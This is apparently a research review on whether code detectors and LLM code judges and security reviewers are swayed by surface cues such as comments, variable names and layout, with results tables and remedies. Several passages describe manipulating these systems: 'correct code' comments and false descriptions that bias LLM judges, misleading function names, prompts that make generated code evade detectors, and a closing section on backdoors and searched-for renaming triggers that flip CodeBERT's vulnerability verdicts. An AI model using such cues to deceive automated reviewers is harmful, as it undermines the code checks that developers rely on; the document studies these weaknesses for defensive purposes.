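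An attribution method suggested that the detectors gave too much weight to features of contest code such as `#define` lines and `class Solution`, the wrapper supplied by the practice site LeetCode. Comment markers and explanatory words often led them to mislabel unfamiliar human-written code as machine-written. Orel and colleagues note that contest solutions have few comments, whereas research code often includes long explanations. A detector trained on contest code could therefore learn to treat comments as a sign of machine authorship, and then flag code by scientists who document their work.

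They also looked for samples that every detector got wrong, and found only human code labelled as machine-written. They take this as a sign that detectors recognise machine code well but struggle with the variety of human code. It is plausible that detectors struggle with human code, but this result doesn't show that they recognise machine code well. If even one detector labels everything "machine-written", it gets every machine sample right, so there can be no machine sample that all the detectors get wrong.

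Poor results on new kinds of code aren't inevitable. The SemEval competition also provided contest code for training and tested detectors on new languages and kinds of software. A CodeBERT baseline scored an F1 of 0.305, far below the 0.965 of the CodeBERT detector in *Whitespaces Don't Lie*. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, reached 0.789. They fine-tuned a language model with a low learning rate and a single pass through the training data, and balanced its programming languages so that Python didn't dominate.

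### What happens when the generator changes

Machine style changes as developers release new models, and Djire (2026) argues in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* that this makes detectors obsolete. The study tested three existing detectors and eight general-purpose language models on solutions to 18 programming problems. Each problem had one solution written by a person and one from each of seven systems, ranging from StarCoder to GitHub Copilot. Two of the detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, labelled practically everything "machine-written", so their accuracy was 50% for every system and their F1 for recognising human code was zero.

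This failure is serious, but it isn't evidence that detectors get worse as generators change. Every mistake was on the 18 human solutions, which were the same in the comparisons for all seven systems. A newer or older generator would have changed only the machine-written code, which the detectors classified correctly. GPT-Sniffer failed even in the comparison with ChatGPT, whose code it was built to recognise. The study also didn't follow any detector over time, and all seven systems date from 2023 or earlier.

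Djire's results for Claude Sonnet 5 are better evidence that the generator matters. When the prompt told Claude to look at names and comments first, its accuracy was 94% if the machine half of the code came from ChatGPT and 49% if that half came from Amazon's CodeWhisperer. The human half was the same in both tests, so apart from small variations between runs, the difference must come from the machine code. The scores imply that Claude mistook nearly all of CodeWhisperer's solutions for human work. The exact percentages mean little because there were only 18 problems.

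Xu and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human files, then tested it on files from the four models used to train the detectors and from four other models. The share that a CodeBERT detector caught fell from 48.9% on the first group to 37.5% on the second, while their own detector caught 79.4% and 80.1%. But the two groups of models were contemporary, so this doesn't show how well a detector would work on models released two years later. To measure a detector's half-life, researchers would have to freeze it and test it on generators in order of release, using the same human code throughout.

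Identifying which model wrote a piece of code is harder than recognising that some model wrote it. *AICD Bench* includes a task in which detectors must attribute code to a human or to one of 11 model families. The average macro F1 was 0.149 for models that appeared in training and 0.046 for new members of the same families. The best detector labelled 48% of the code from the StarCoder family as human-written. Orel and colleagues suggest that this is because StarCoder was trained mostly on human code and its output closely resembles that code.

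Users can also change a model's style without changing the model. For *Droid*, researchers used various prompts asking models to "write like a human", and trained other models to prefer human solutions to machine ones. The commercial detector GPTZero flagged 10% of the resulting code, while *Droid*'s own detector, trained on such examples, flagged 92%. These methods therefore removed the familiar signs of machine writing but left or created others that a detector could learn.

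### Are comments a fair clue?

A comment that a model wrote is real evidence about who wrote the file, but anyone can delete it. Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning*, measured the effect on a detector that needs no labelled examples. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask a language model what task the code might have been written for.
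2. Put this description in front of the code and measure how uncertain the model is about each token.
3. Average the uncertainty over the code tokens, leaving out comments. Low uncertainty suggests a machine author.

The description matters because it specifies what the program is for, so the model's remaining uncertainty reflects how the author chose to write the code. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, uncertainty alone gave an AUROC of 0.56. With four guessed descriptions, the AUROC rose to 0.94.

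Deleting all comments lowered the AUROC by less than 0.001 on MBPP and from 0.94 to 0.91 on APPS, which has harder problems. The drops are small partly because the score excludes comments, which only help the model predict the code that follows. The tests used generators from 2024 or earlier.

Comments mattered more to the detector built by Xu and colleagues, which does score them. Leaving them out lowered its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.80, but at a threshold that flags 1% of human files, the share of files with machine code that it caught fell from 47% to 21%. Comments alone gave a higher AUROC (0.79) than code tokens alone (0.74). Ashkenazi and colleagues don't report how deleting comments affects their detector at a strict threshold, so we can't tell from its small drop in AUROC how much worse it would perform in practice.

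### False alarms on older human code

The clearest test of false alarms is to run a detector on code from before language models were widely used, because almost any file it flags as machine-written must be a mistake. Xu and colleagues ran four versions of their detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, keeping the thresholds that had flagged 1% of human files during development. The four versions flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of the older files.

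The rates varied by language. The basic version flagged 0.28% of Java files and 1.42% of PHP files. The highest rate for any version was 4.31%, on Dart, though this was only 11 of 255 files. Judging smaller pieces of code was much less reliable. The version that marks individual lines flagged 17% of the human-written lines, so a highlighted line is weak grounds for an accusation.

The low false-positive rates for whole files come with many missed detections. At a similarly strict threshold, the basic version caught 79% of the files a model had written from a specification, but only 12% of those it had completed and 6% of those in which it had filled gaps. Ashkenazi and colleagues report that their detector caught about 84% of machine-written solutions on APPS, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the human ones.

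The older files also came from public repositories, like the human files in training, so they don't show what would happen with contest entries or students' homework. *Droid* gives an idea of the risk. CoDet-M4, an earlier detector, wrongly flagged 62% of *Droid*'s human samples, and 4% after retraining on *Droid*'s data.

### A test for style cues

The evidence suggests treating a style cue as legitimate if it still points to the same kind of writer, or the same person, when the task, project, formatter and generator change. One way to test this is to check the cue separately in each setting before training a model. Suppose comments appear in 60% of machine-written contest solutions and 20% of human ones. The rule "comments mean a machine" then has a balanced accuracy of (60 + 80)/2 = 70%. If comments appear in 60% of machine-written research code and 70% of human research code, the rule's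 balanced accuracy there is (60 + 30)/2 = 45%. An overall score on mostly contest code would hide this reversal.

To test a whole detector, researchers can hold out one group from training at a time: all solutions to certain problems, all files from certain projects, or all code from certain generators. They should also run the same formatter over human and machine code. Authorship studies need code by the same people from different projects and years, which a single contest can't supply. Researchers should report false alarms on human code separately for each test, because many of the failures so far came from unfamiliar human code rather than new generators.

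By this rule, an unused template is good evidence across the problems of one contest but poor evidence elsewhere. Xu and colleagues' detector did fairly well on new projects, code with its formatting erased, and code from new models of the same period. It did much worse on other collections of code, so it hasn't passed the whole test.

The range of settings should match the intended use, so a contest organiser can reasonably rely on a cue that works only in contests. How a cue fails also matters. If a formatter erases someone's indentation habits, the evidence disappears and a good detector should become less certain. But a detector trained on contests may become more certain of the wrong answer when a scientist writes thorough comments.

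## Are language models that judge or review code swayed by appearance?

An LLM judge is a large language model asked to grade code, pick the better of two solutions or say whether a program has a security flaw. Developers use judges when they have no tests to run or too much code for people to check. A detector trained on BigVul learns its task from labelled functions, so it can learn to associate a certain indentation with vulnerability. A judge usually gets only a prompt with the instructions and the code, so if its verdicts depend on appearance, the cause must lie in its pretraining, its later tuning or the prompt.

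Language models that judge code have several plausible sources of bias. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that models learn from text written by people, who trust experts and cling to first impressions, and they cite evidence that later tuning adds further biases. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes self-preference, the tendency of some model judges to favour answers that resemble their own output.

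The word "shortcut" still fits, because code with an expert's name on it may well be correct more often than other code. A judge that relied on the name would then often be right but would miss the expert's mistakes. The word fits less well because nobody can easily count how often a cue accompanied good code in the pretraining text, the way Arp and colleagues counted buffer sizes, so the correlation remains a guess. Some cues, such as a comment that reads "correct code", are also claims about the program, and relying on them is closer to believing what someone says than to matching a pattern.

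### Comments, names and unused functions

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested six language models as judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The models judged human-written solutions to beginner contest problems in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language, the researchers took 200 problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution, and deleted all comments from the code. A judge received the problem and one solution, reasoned step by step and answered "correct" or "incorrect".

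They then changed the programs in six ways that don't affect what a program does. Four each added a different kind of comment: the words "correct code", a claim that an expert wrote the program, a claim that a beginner wrote it, and two or three false descriptions of what the code does. The fifth gave every variable a random 24-letter name, and the sixth added a function that the program never calls. The table shows the results for two of the judges on Python.

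| Version of the program | GPT-4o: correct accepted | GPT-4o: wrong accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| Beginner author | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
| False description | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
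| Random long names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |

Most of the changes made a judge more lenient or stricter towards correct and wrong programs alike. With "correct code" at the top, GPT-4o accepted more of both, and its balanced accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 71.6%. None of the six changes moved GPT-4o's balanced accuracy by as much as three points. The false descriptions lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's balanced accuracy more, from 72.5% to 67.1%. A change in leniency alone still matters because it can reverse the verdict on a particular program. A benchmark that relied on such a judge would also overrate any model that labels its own code as correct.

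Across all the judges and languages, the sizes and directions were as follows:

- "Correct code" pushed verdicts towards "correct". The average shift ranged from about 9 percentage points for GPT-4o to 29 for the smaller Llama.
- False descriptions pushed them towards "incorrect" in all but one case, by 15.3 points on average.
- The beginner comment also pushed towards "incorrect", by 5.6 points on average.
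- Random names pushed towards "correct" in 80% of cases, with an average shift of 4.3 points.
- A single unused function shifted accuracy by 3.1 points, in no consistent direction.

The expert comment had little effect in most tests. It serves as a control because it stood in the same place as the "correct code" comment. The presence of a comment wasn't enough to make the judges lenient, so the wording must have mattered.

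One of the problems is to calculate how long a group needs to travel through six cities when each vehicle on the way has limited room. The correct solution finds the vehicle with the least room and calculates the time from that. A judge accepted this program but rejected it when it came with a false description, a beginner comment or an unused function. The judge repeated the false description in its reasoning. In an example where a wrong program was labelled as correct, the reasoning was sound but the verdict was still "correct". Random names, however, led to mistakes in the reasoning itself.

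Moon and colleagues also varied the length of the random names, with Gemini 2.0 Flash judging Python code. Compared with the original names, the judge was stricter when the random names had one letter and more lenient when they had two or more. The leniency grew with length up to 48 letters, the longest tested. The researchers suggest that judges treat long names as a sign of sophistication. Alternatively, long strings of random letters may make a program harder to follow, so that the judge reports fewer faults, whether or not they are real. Testing long but descriptive names would help to separate the two explanations.

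In Face/Off, by contrast, neutral names made GPT-4o-mini accept fewer correct descriptions of code. But the tasks differ, because the names in a wrong contest solution can be as well chosen as those in a correct one.

Adding more unused functions had a clearer effect than adding one. Eight of them made the Python programs more than five times as long. Gemini 2.0 Flash then accepted 89% of the correct programs, up from 80%, and 53% of the wrong ones, up from 37%. It also became slightly worse at telling the two apart, with its balanced accuracy falling from 71.6% to 68.0%.

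Larger models weren't reliably more robust. False descriptions shifted accuracy by an average of 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini, and by 19.1 points for the larger Llama and 11.7 for the smaller one. But the smaller models' accuracy could not fall as far because it started lower. The smaller Llama accepted only 12% of correct Python programs without false descriptions and 2% with them, while GPT-4o still accepted 71% as many with them as without. By this relative measure, the larger model in each pair was more robust. Each was also slightly less affected by "correct code" than its smaller counterpart.

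### Notes that praise one of two answers

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added notes about the code to the prompt without changing the code itself. Each judge compared two answers to the same task, one correct and one faulty, and had to write its own answer before choosing. The 5,352 pairs came from the public benchmark CodeJudgeBench and covered writing code, repairing code and writing tests.

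Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, always with the cue attached to the first answer. One cue described that answer's tone as confident and the other's as hesitant. Others described the first answer as a refined revision, as following an expert handbook, or as long and detailed. A cue that improves a judge's decisions should raise accuracy in both orders, whereas one that only makes the first answer more attractive should raise it in one order and lower it in the other. The table shows the code-writing results for two small open models, in per cent, with averages calculated from the two orders.

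| Judge | Note about the first answer | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 67.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| | Confident tone | 76.4 | 66.9 | 71.6 |
| | Refined revision | 76.7 | 65.5 | 71.1 |
| | Long and detailed | 57.6 | 80.2 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | 61.0 | 44.3 | 52.6 |
| | Confident tone | 92.6 | 8.4 | 50.5 |
| | Refined revision | 86.9 | 16.8 | 51.9 |
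| | Long and detailed | 30.4 | 72.1 | 51.2 |

The notes changed which answer the judges preferred but had little effect on their average accuracy. Praise didn't always help an answer. A note that 90% of developers had preferred the first answer's style made Qwen3-4B less likely to choose it, and both models were less likely to choose answers described as long. This doesn't contradict Moon and colleagues' finding that added code makes a judge lenient, because here the note only mentioned length and the code stayed the same.

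Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was barely better than guessing even without a note, so its results mostly show what happens when a judge can't tell the answers apart. Given the same code-writing pair twice, it made the same choice only 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With the note about tone, this rose to 86%, but its choices were no more accurate, so consistent choices don't show that a judge is reliable. In one hard example, the note raised the model's probability for the first answer, which was correct, from 0.012 to 0.707.

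Zhao and colleagues chose these two models to compare a general model with one specialised in code, and the specialised one was much easier to sway. Specialisation may not be the reason, since the models also differ in size and generation. Qwen3-4B answered in the required form on only about 44% of inputs, against 99% for the specialised model, so its accuracy of around 70% must exclude the unusable answers. If those came mostly from hard pairs, its scores are too high.

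The study also reports results for a commercial GPT model, but the table probably contains an error. For all three tasks and all 11 notes, the change in GPT's overall accuracy is identical to Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places. For example, the note about tone adds 8.88 points on code writing for both, and the note about length subtracts 9.94. Independent measurements of two models would almost never agree in all 33 cases, so the GPT figures shouldn't count as evidence until somebody explains the match.

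Some of the notes would also be good evidence if they were true. A revision "edited for clarity and correctness" is more likely to work than the draft it replaced, so a judge unsure about the code has a reason to prefer it, and a much better reason than a confident tone.

### Names and context in security review

In 2023, Ullah, Han and colleagues used the same kind of small, harmless edits to test language models that look for security flaws. They asked models whether short C and Python programs contained a particular kind of flaw, then asked again after each change (*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*). The table combines the results for five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Code Llama and two versions of Google's PaLM 2. Each change has 168 tests, counting each combination of model, prompt and program once.

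| Change to the program | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Random parameter names | 7 (4%) |
| Random function name | 8 (5%) |
| Extra white space | 9 (5%) |
| Random code in a comment | 12 (7%) |
| Variables named after vulnerability terms | 6 (4%) |
| Safe function renamed `vulnerable` | 37 (22%) |
| Unsafe function renamed `non_vulnerable` | 56 (33%) |

Misleading function names did several times as much harm as random ones, the same pattern as in trained detectors. Naming variables after vulnerability terms, such as `buffer`, did very little, perhaps because such a word suggests a topic without indicating whether the code is vulnerable. The small figures may be partly noise, because GPT-4 and one of the PaLM 2 models sometimes gave different answers when Ullah and colleagues repeated a prompt. They also tested the random and misleading names on different sets of programs.

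GPT-4 was much harder to fool than the two PaLM 2 models. The name `non_vulnerable` turned 3 of GPT-4's 36 answers from right to wrong, compared with 37 of the PaLM 2 models' 72. GPT-4 had more trouble with familiar library functions. It flagged a program as vulnerable even though the program used `strcat` safely, apparently because that function often causes overflows.

The context around the code can matter too. Shahriar and colleagues tested eight models, three of them commercial, on code in three languages. They kept the code fixed and varied one of three things:

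- **The author.** The prompt credited the code to a principal security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer.
- **An earlier result.** It said that a previous analysis had found the code safe or vulnerable.
- **The request.** It asked for the same review in reassuring or alarming terms.

Susceptibility here is how far recall and the false-alarm rate moved between the reassuring and alarming versions. It averaged 18.4% for cues about the author, 23.5% for the earlier result and 33.2% for the request. Recall and false alarms changed by similar amounts, so precision stayed almost flat. The cues changed how readily the models flagged code without making them better at finding flaws, and the models often switched to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw. Susceptibility was 1.3 to 2 times as high for flaws that take reasoning to detect as for those with a recognisable surface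 pattern.

The wording of the request had the largest effect, which is also the easiest to defend. A human reviewer might reasonably set a different threshold when asked to verify that code meets a standard than when asked to hunt for threats. An earlier scan is evidence if the scanner is reliable. The author's job title is the weakest evidence of the three and had the smallest effect.

Results conflict on whether misleading comments affect these models. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Thornton found that they had no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples, though a test of that size could miss a change of several percentage points. The same paper cites another experiment in which comments with false safety claims misled detectors based on language models, so anyone who can write comments in the code may be able to mislead such detectors deliberately.

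### Do stronger models depend less on appearance?

One possible objection is that many of these models are small or old, and that a strong model with time to reason would not be swayed by appearance. The best test of this is *Beyond True or False*, which ran ten models on 100 simple Juliet programs before and after rewriting them with transformations drawn from a set of 26 harmless ones, including renaming and adding dead code. The table gives a version of F1, in per cent, that counts a detection only if the model also names the right cause. The last four models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

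| Model | General question | Type of weakness named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 → 12 | 69 → 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 → 24 | 51 → 58 |
| QwQ-32B | 89 → 72 | 89 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75 → 58 | 87 → 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 → 23 | 96 → 80 |
| Grok-4 | 69 → 24 | 93 → 73 |

Reasoning models lost less of their score than other models when the code was rewritten, but each still lost at least 15 points under both prompts. When the prompt asked a general question, the four reasoning models kept 58% of their average score and the six other models kept 39%. When the prompt named the type of weakness, the figures were 79% and 73%. Of the ten models, only Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher after the rewriting, which it did when the prompt named the weakness. It explicitly identified the inserted changes.

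The experiment applied its transformations together, so it can't show how much of the drop came from changing names. Before rewriting the programs, the researchers also removed the comments and function names in Juliet that gave away the answer. It is unclear whether the original versions in the comparison still had them. If they did, part of the drop came from removing those clues.

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step is a weaker remedy. Moon and colleagues' judges all reasoned this way and were still swayed. In the 2023 tests, harmless edits turned 12 of GPT-4's 84 answers from right to wrong under one step-by-step prompt, and none under a direct question or a step-by-step prompt with worked examples. However, GPT-4 gave fewer correct answers to the direct question to begin with, so fewer could become wrong. The reasoning versions that Huang and colleagues trained were more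 stable than the others but missed more flaws.

A long explanation doesn't show that a model found the flaw. *Beyond True or False* found that 30.3% of correct verdicts on real vulnerabilities came with the wrong cause. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function but blamed a call to `sprintf`. The call at fault was to `strncpy`, which the model praised as "good practice".

Tests can check a program without relying on how it looks. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write at least three tests for each problem and work through them without running the program. This reduced the effect of false descriptions from 11 points to 3 on correct programs and from 13 to 3 on wrong ones. The words "correct code" still raised the acceptance rate for correct programs by 8 points, the same as without the tests. The extra step also lowered average accuracy on the unaltered programs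 from 71.6% to 66.8%, perhaps because the judge predicted some outputs incorrectly.

None of these experiments let the judge run the code. Running it should help, because renaming variables doesn't change a program's output. But the judge would still have to choose the tests and decide what output to expect, and a false comment could influence both. Security flaws are even harder to catch this way, since a program can pass many ordinary tests and remain vulnerable. A direct experiment would give a current model the same programs with and without a "correct code" comment, let it run them in half of the trials, and count how many verdicts the comment changes in each half.

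## Can training or preprocessing remove the dependence?

A formatter can make a vulnerability detector insensitive to layout, whatever the detector has learned. Suppose a program n rewrites every function in one fixed style, and the detector f receives only the rewritten text. If x and x′ differ only in layout, and n turns both into the same text, then

f(n(x)) = f(n(x′))

The guarantee depends on the formatter, because a tool that keeps some of the programmer's line breaks preserves part of the original layout. Removing the layout cue also doesn't mean that the detector can find flaws without it.

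### One style for all code

Imgrund and colleagues retrained LineVul in two ways. For the normalised version, they formatted all training functions in a single style but left variable names alone, so they could still measure the effect of names. For the pre-tokenised version, they used a parser to split the code into tokens and joined these with single spaces. This removed all line breaks and indentation. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

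| Test functions | Original LineVul | Normalised | Pre-tokenised |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, original layout | 93.09 | 83.62 | 65.21 |
| BigVul, average over rewritten versions | 58.71 | 67.46 | 65.02 |
| BigVul, comments deleted and names randomised | 50.44 | 55.77 | 60.30 |
| Chromium and Debian | 50 | 64 | 55 |

LineVul scored 9.5 points lower on BigVul's original layout when its training code was normalised. The higher score probably overstated the model's skill, because the version trained on unnormalised code did no better than guessing on Chromium and Debian, where the normalised version reached 64%.

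The remaining 83.62% is probably inflated too, since this version scored only about 68% on formatted functions, which is much closer to its result on the two outside projects.

The pre-tokenised version was the most stable but not the most useful. Its score was almost the same on the original layout as on average over rewritten versions, but it scored only 55% on the new projects, Chromium and Debian. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that pre-tokenised code looks too different from the code the model was first trained on. They still recommend pre-tokenisation for getting an unbiased estimate of performance, but here the estimate was 65%, ten points above the detector's score on the new projects.

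Formatting the code leaves names and comments in place, and the normalised version lost about 12 points when these changed too. A program can also hide names by replacing them with placeholders before the detector receives the code, as older detectors often did. But numbering the placeholders by order of appearance can preserve a clue, as it did in the cleaned pair of Juliet programs. Numbering them in a random order for each function would remove that clue.

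### Counterexamples

Deleting comments from the training data removes only one cue, and LineVul did well on BigVul without comments. Adding a patched version of each vulnerable function counters more cues, because any cue that both versions share can no longer predict the label. The patched versions address the failure that Das and colleagues found, in which detectors kept flagging code after an edit had removed the flaw.

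Real patches are scarce, so *VISION* used a language model to make counterexamples. The researchers took PrimeVul functions that concern one kind of weakness, a failure to check input, and asked GPT-4o-mini to make each safe function vulnerable and each vulnerable one safe with as little change as possible. They then trained a graph-based detector on different mixtures of original and edited functions. The test set contained 1,378 original functions, each paired with its edited version.

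| Originals in training | Accuracy | Both versions right | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 97.8% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 3.8% |
| 0% | 79.9% | 41.5% | 0.4% |

The edited functions may have introduced a new artifact that contributes to these very large gains. Only 429 of the 13,778 original functions were vulnerable, so in the full dataset, 97% of the vulnerable functions were edited by GPT-4o-mini and 97% of the safe ones are originals. The rule "edited means vulnerable" would therefore judge about 97% of pairs correctly. In one published example, the edit adds a parameter called `user_input` and a comment that begins "Introduced vulnerability". A graph-based detector would receive the parameter name, though it may never receive the comment.

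In the training sets, the researchers repeated the rarer kinds of example until each class had the intended mixture of original and edited functions, so the rule alone would not have fitted them. But a detector could still memorise the few repeated functions and apply the rule to all the others. It would then reverse the pairs whose original was the vulnerable version, which make up 3.1% of the dataset. The detector trained on equal parts original and edited functions reversed 3.8% of its pairs, which fits this explanation. The one trained on 60% originals reversed none, so it can't have relied on the rule alone.

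The comparison with the detector trained only on originals is also hard to interpret. That detector learned from only about 340 different vulnerable functions and caught 3.6% of the flaws in the test set, so it may have lacked examples rather than relied on a shortcut. Separate scores for real and generated flaws would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Training on pairs of representations

Augmentation adds rewritten copies of the training functions with the same labels. Risse and Böhme found that a model's gains from one kind of rewriting don't carry over to other kinds.

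Contrastive training works on the model's internal representations instead of its verdicts. It pulls the representations of some functions together and pushes others apart. A common form uses three functions at a time: an anchor a, a function p that should be close to it, and a function n that should be further away. With d as the distance between two representations and k as a chosen margin, the loss is

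L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + k)

Suppose a is a vulnerable function, p is the same function with new variable names, and n is the patched version of a. If renaming moves the representation by 0.6, the patch moves it by 0.2, and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.6 - 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.9. Training reduces the loss until the patch moves the representation at least 0.5 further than the renaming does.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) lists six studies that use contrastive training for vulnerability detection. One such detector, SVulD, is a version of UniXcoder trained to separate functions by what they do even when their text is similar. But the results in *UntrustVul* (2025) give little sign that SVulD relies on the right lines of code. The paper compared the lines each detector relied on, according to the model's attention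 or an attribution method, with the lines known to be faulty. It counted a prediction as untrustworthy if the lines common to both sets made up at most half of their combined lines. By this measure, 88% to 93% of SVulD's predictions were untrustworthy, depending on the dataset, compared with 81% to 90% of LineVul's.

This is a strict threshold, and attention may not show what a model used. The two detectors also flagged very different functions, and on SARD, LineVul made 45 predictions while SVulD made more than 60,000. The figures therefore don't show that contrastive training increased the dependence on irrelevant code, but they are no evidence that it removed it.

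### Averaging over the known cue

CausalVul, a method from Rahman and colleagues, is designed to cancel the influence of variable names and function calls when the detector makes its prediction. It assumes that hidden common causes link these features to vulnerabilities. For example, inexperienced programmers may use the variable name `myvar` more often and also make more mistakes. The name would then help predict vulnerabilities without causing them.

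Let Y be the label, x a function and m a style of naming. An ordinary classifier in effect computes

P(Y | x) = Σₘ P(Y | x, m) P(m | x)

Here P(m | x) is the probability of a naming style given the function. Since the function's own names reveal its style, nearly all the weight falls on that style. CausalVul replaces this weight with the overall frequency of the style:

P(Y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(Y | x, m) P(m)

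The detector makes a prediction for the same function under many naming styles and averages the results, giving common styles more weight. The term do(x) means somebody sets the code to x, so the usual causes of its style no longer affect it.

Suppose a detector gives a function a 0.9 probability of being vulnerable when its names are typical of vulnerable code, and 0.4 when they are typical of safe code. Without adjustment, the detector's classification would change with the names. The adjusted probability averages over both naming styles, so if they are equally common, it is 0.65 whichever names the function has.

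The formula needs a model that keeps the function and its style apart. Rahman and colleagues build one in four steps:

1. Take a training function x and compute its representation r in the last layer of an existing detector.
2. Choose another function, x′, that has the same label and shares the suspect names or calls with x. If necessary, insert them.
3. Compute a second representation, m, from the first four of the detector's twelve layers while it reads x′. Early layers tend to encode simple surface features.
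4. Train a small network to predict the label from r and m together.

Because x and x′ share the suspect cue but are otherwise different functions, training biases m towards that cue. To classify a new function, CausalVul computes its r once and combines it with the m of each of 40 randomly chosen training functions. It then averages the 40 predictions and picks the more likely label, so no single set of names determines the label.

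However, r comes from the complete function, so it can still contain the names. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume r contains the causal features. The other representation, m, comes from a whole function with the same label, so it can also include signs of a real flaw, which the averaging would cancel along with the names.

The table shows F1 before and after CausalVul. Each "after" figure is the best result from the versions that Rahman and colleagues tried for that test, which biases the comparison in the method's favor.

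| Test | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.68 |
| BigVul | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.39 → 0.41 |
| BigVul, misleading names | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.26 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| BigVul, misleading calls | 0.10 → 0.13 | 0.09 → 0.11 | 0.09 → 0.14 |
| Trained on Devign, tested on BigVul | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.11 → 0.11 | 0.10 → 0.12 |
| Trained on BigVul, tested on Devign | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.10 → 0.14 | 0.07 → 0.21 |

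CausalVul slightly raised the scores on ordinary test functions, so ignoring names did not hurt performance there. But most of the dependence on names remained. Misleading names had lowered the three models' F1 on BigVul by 0.12 to 0.20, and CausalVul recovered only 0.01 to 0.04 of that loss. It did better against misleading calls on Devign, where it raised UniXcoder's F1 from 0.35 to 0.57, though one version lowered GraphCodeBERT's score on the same test from 0.47 to 0.35.

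The paper's largest gains come from very low starting points. The "100%" improvement on altered code is a rise from 0.05 to 0.10, and the "200%" improvement on a new dataset is UniXcoder's rise from 0.07 to 0.21. On Devign, a detector that flagged a random 14% of functions would also score about 0.21, so UniXcoder may simply have flagged more functions. Precision and recall would show whether this explains the gain.

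The method is limited because someone must identify the artifact in advance. Rahman and colleagues chose names and calls, so a detector that relied on indentation could continue to do so. *UntrustVul* suggests that this gap may be large. The study applied CausalVul's renaming and inserted calls to BigVul and treated any prediction that changed as untrustworthy. For three of the four detectors, this test identified untrustworthy predictions with an F1 between 0.01 and 0.04. According to the study, the detectors may have relied on other cues, or the edits may have been too weak to change their predictions.

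### Remedies that don't need the cue's name

Causal graph learning asks the model to find the irrelevant part of the code itself. Imgrund and colleagues used a detector of this kind, CGIN. It gives every node and edge of a program's graph a relevance score and uses the scores to split the graph into a "causal" part and a "trivial" part. Training has three goals:

- The causal part alone should predict the correct label.
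- The trivial part alone should give both labels equal probability.
- The causal part should still predict the correct label when combined with the trivial part of another, randomly chosen program.

CGIN's recombination breaks the link between a flaw and the code that usually surrounds it. For example, if vulnerable functions often contain a certain logging call, CGIN also trains on the same flaws surrounded by code from safe functions.

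CGIN had a balanced accuracy of about 62% both on BigVul and averaged over the rewritten versions. That accuracy is stable but modest, and slightly below that of ReVeal, an ordinary graph-based detector, though CGIN held up better on obfuscated code. The two detectors differ in design and size, so finding the cause of the difference would require testing CGIN without the recombination.

The training goals don't separate a cause from an artifact that predicts the label equally well. A model trained on Juliet could put the telltale `static void` declaration in the "causal" part and meet all three goals almost perfectly.

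Other methods, developed for images and ordinary text, don't need a list of artifacts. Li, Liu and Ren (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, observed that examples affected by a spurious feature tend to be scattered in a model's internal representation, and used this to find and neutralise the feature. Accuracy on the group of examples where the model did worst rose by more than 20%. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, instead selected training examples both with and without the spurious pattern, and got good results with as little as 10% of the data. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system that looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, uses rewritten texts to check whether they affect the predictions, and removes them.

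None of the three papers reports results on code. Selecting examples also requires enough cases where the cue and the label disagree. A dataset like Juliet has very few, so someone would have to write new ones.

### Removing triggers that a search has found

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training, so that a secret trigger in the input produces the answer the attacker wants. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for triggers that work in the same way in models trained on clean data. For a target label y, they searched for a sequence of tokens t that minimises the average loss

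L(t) = average over x of ℓ(f(x ⊕ t), y)

Here x ⊕ t is a function with t inserted as a variable or function name, and ℓ is small when the model predicts y. A good trigger pushes many functions towards the same label. For example, renaming `device_id` to `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` made CodeBERT classify a vulnerable function as safe.

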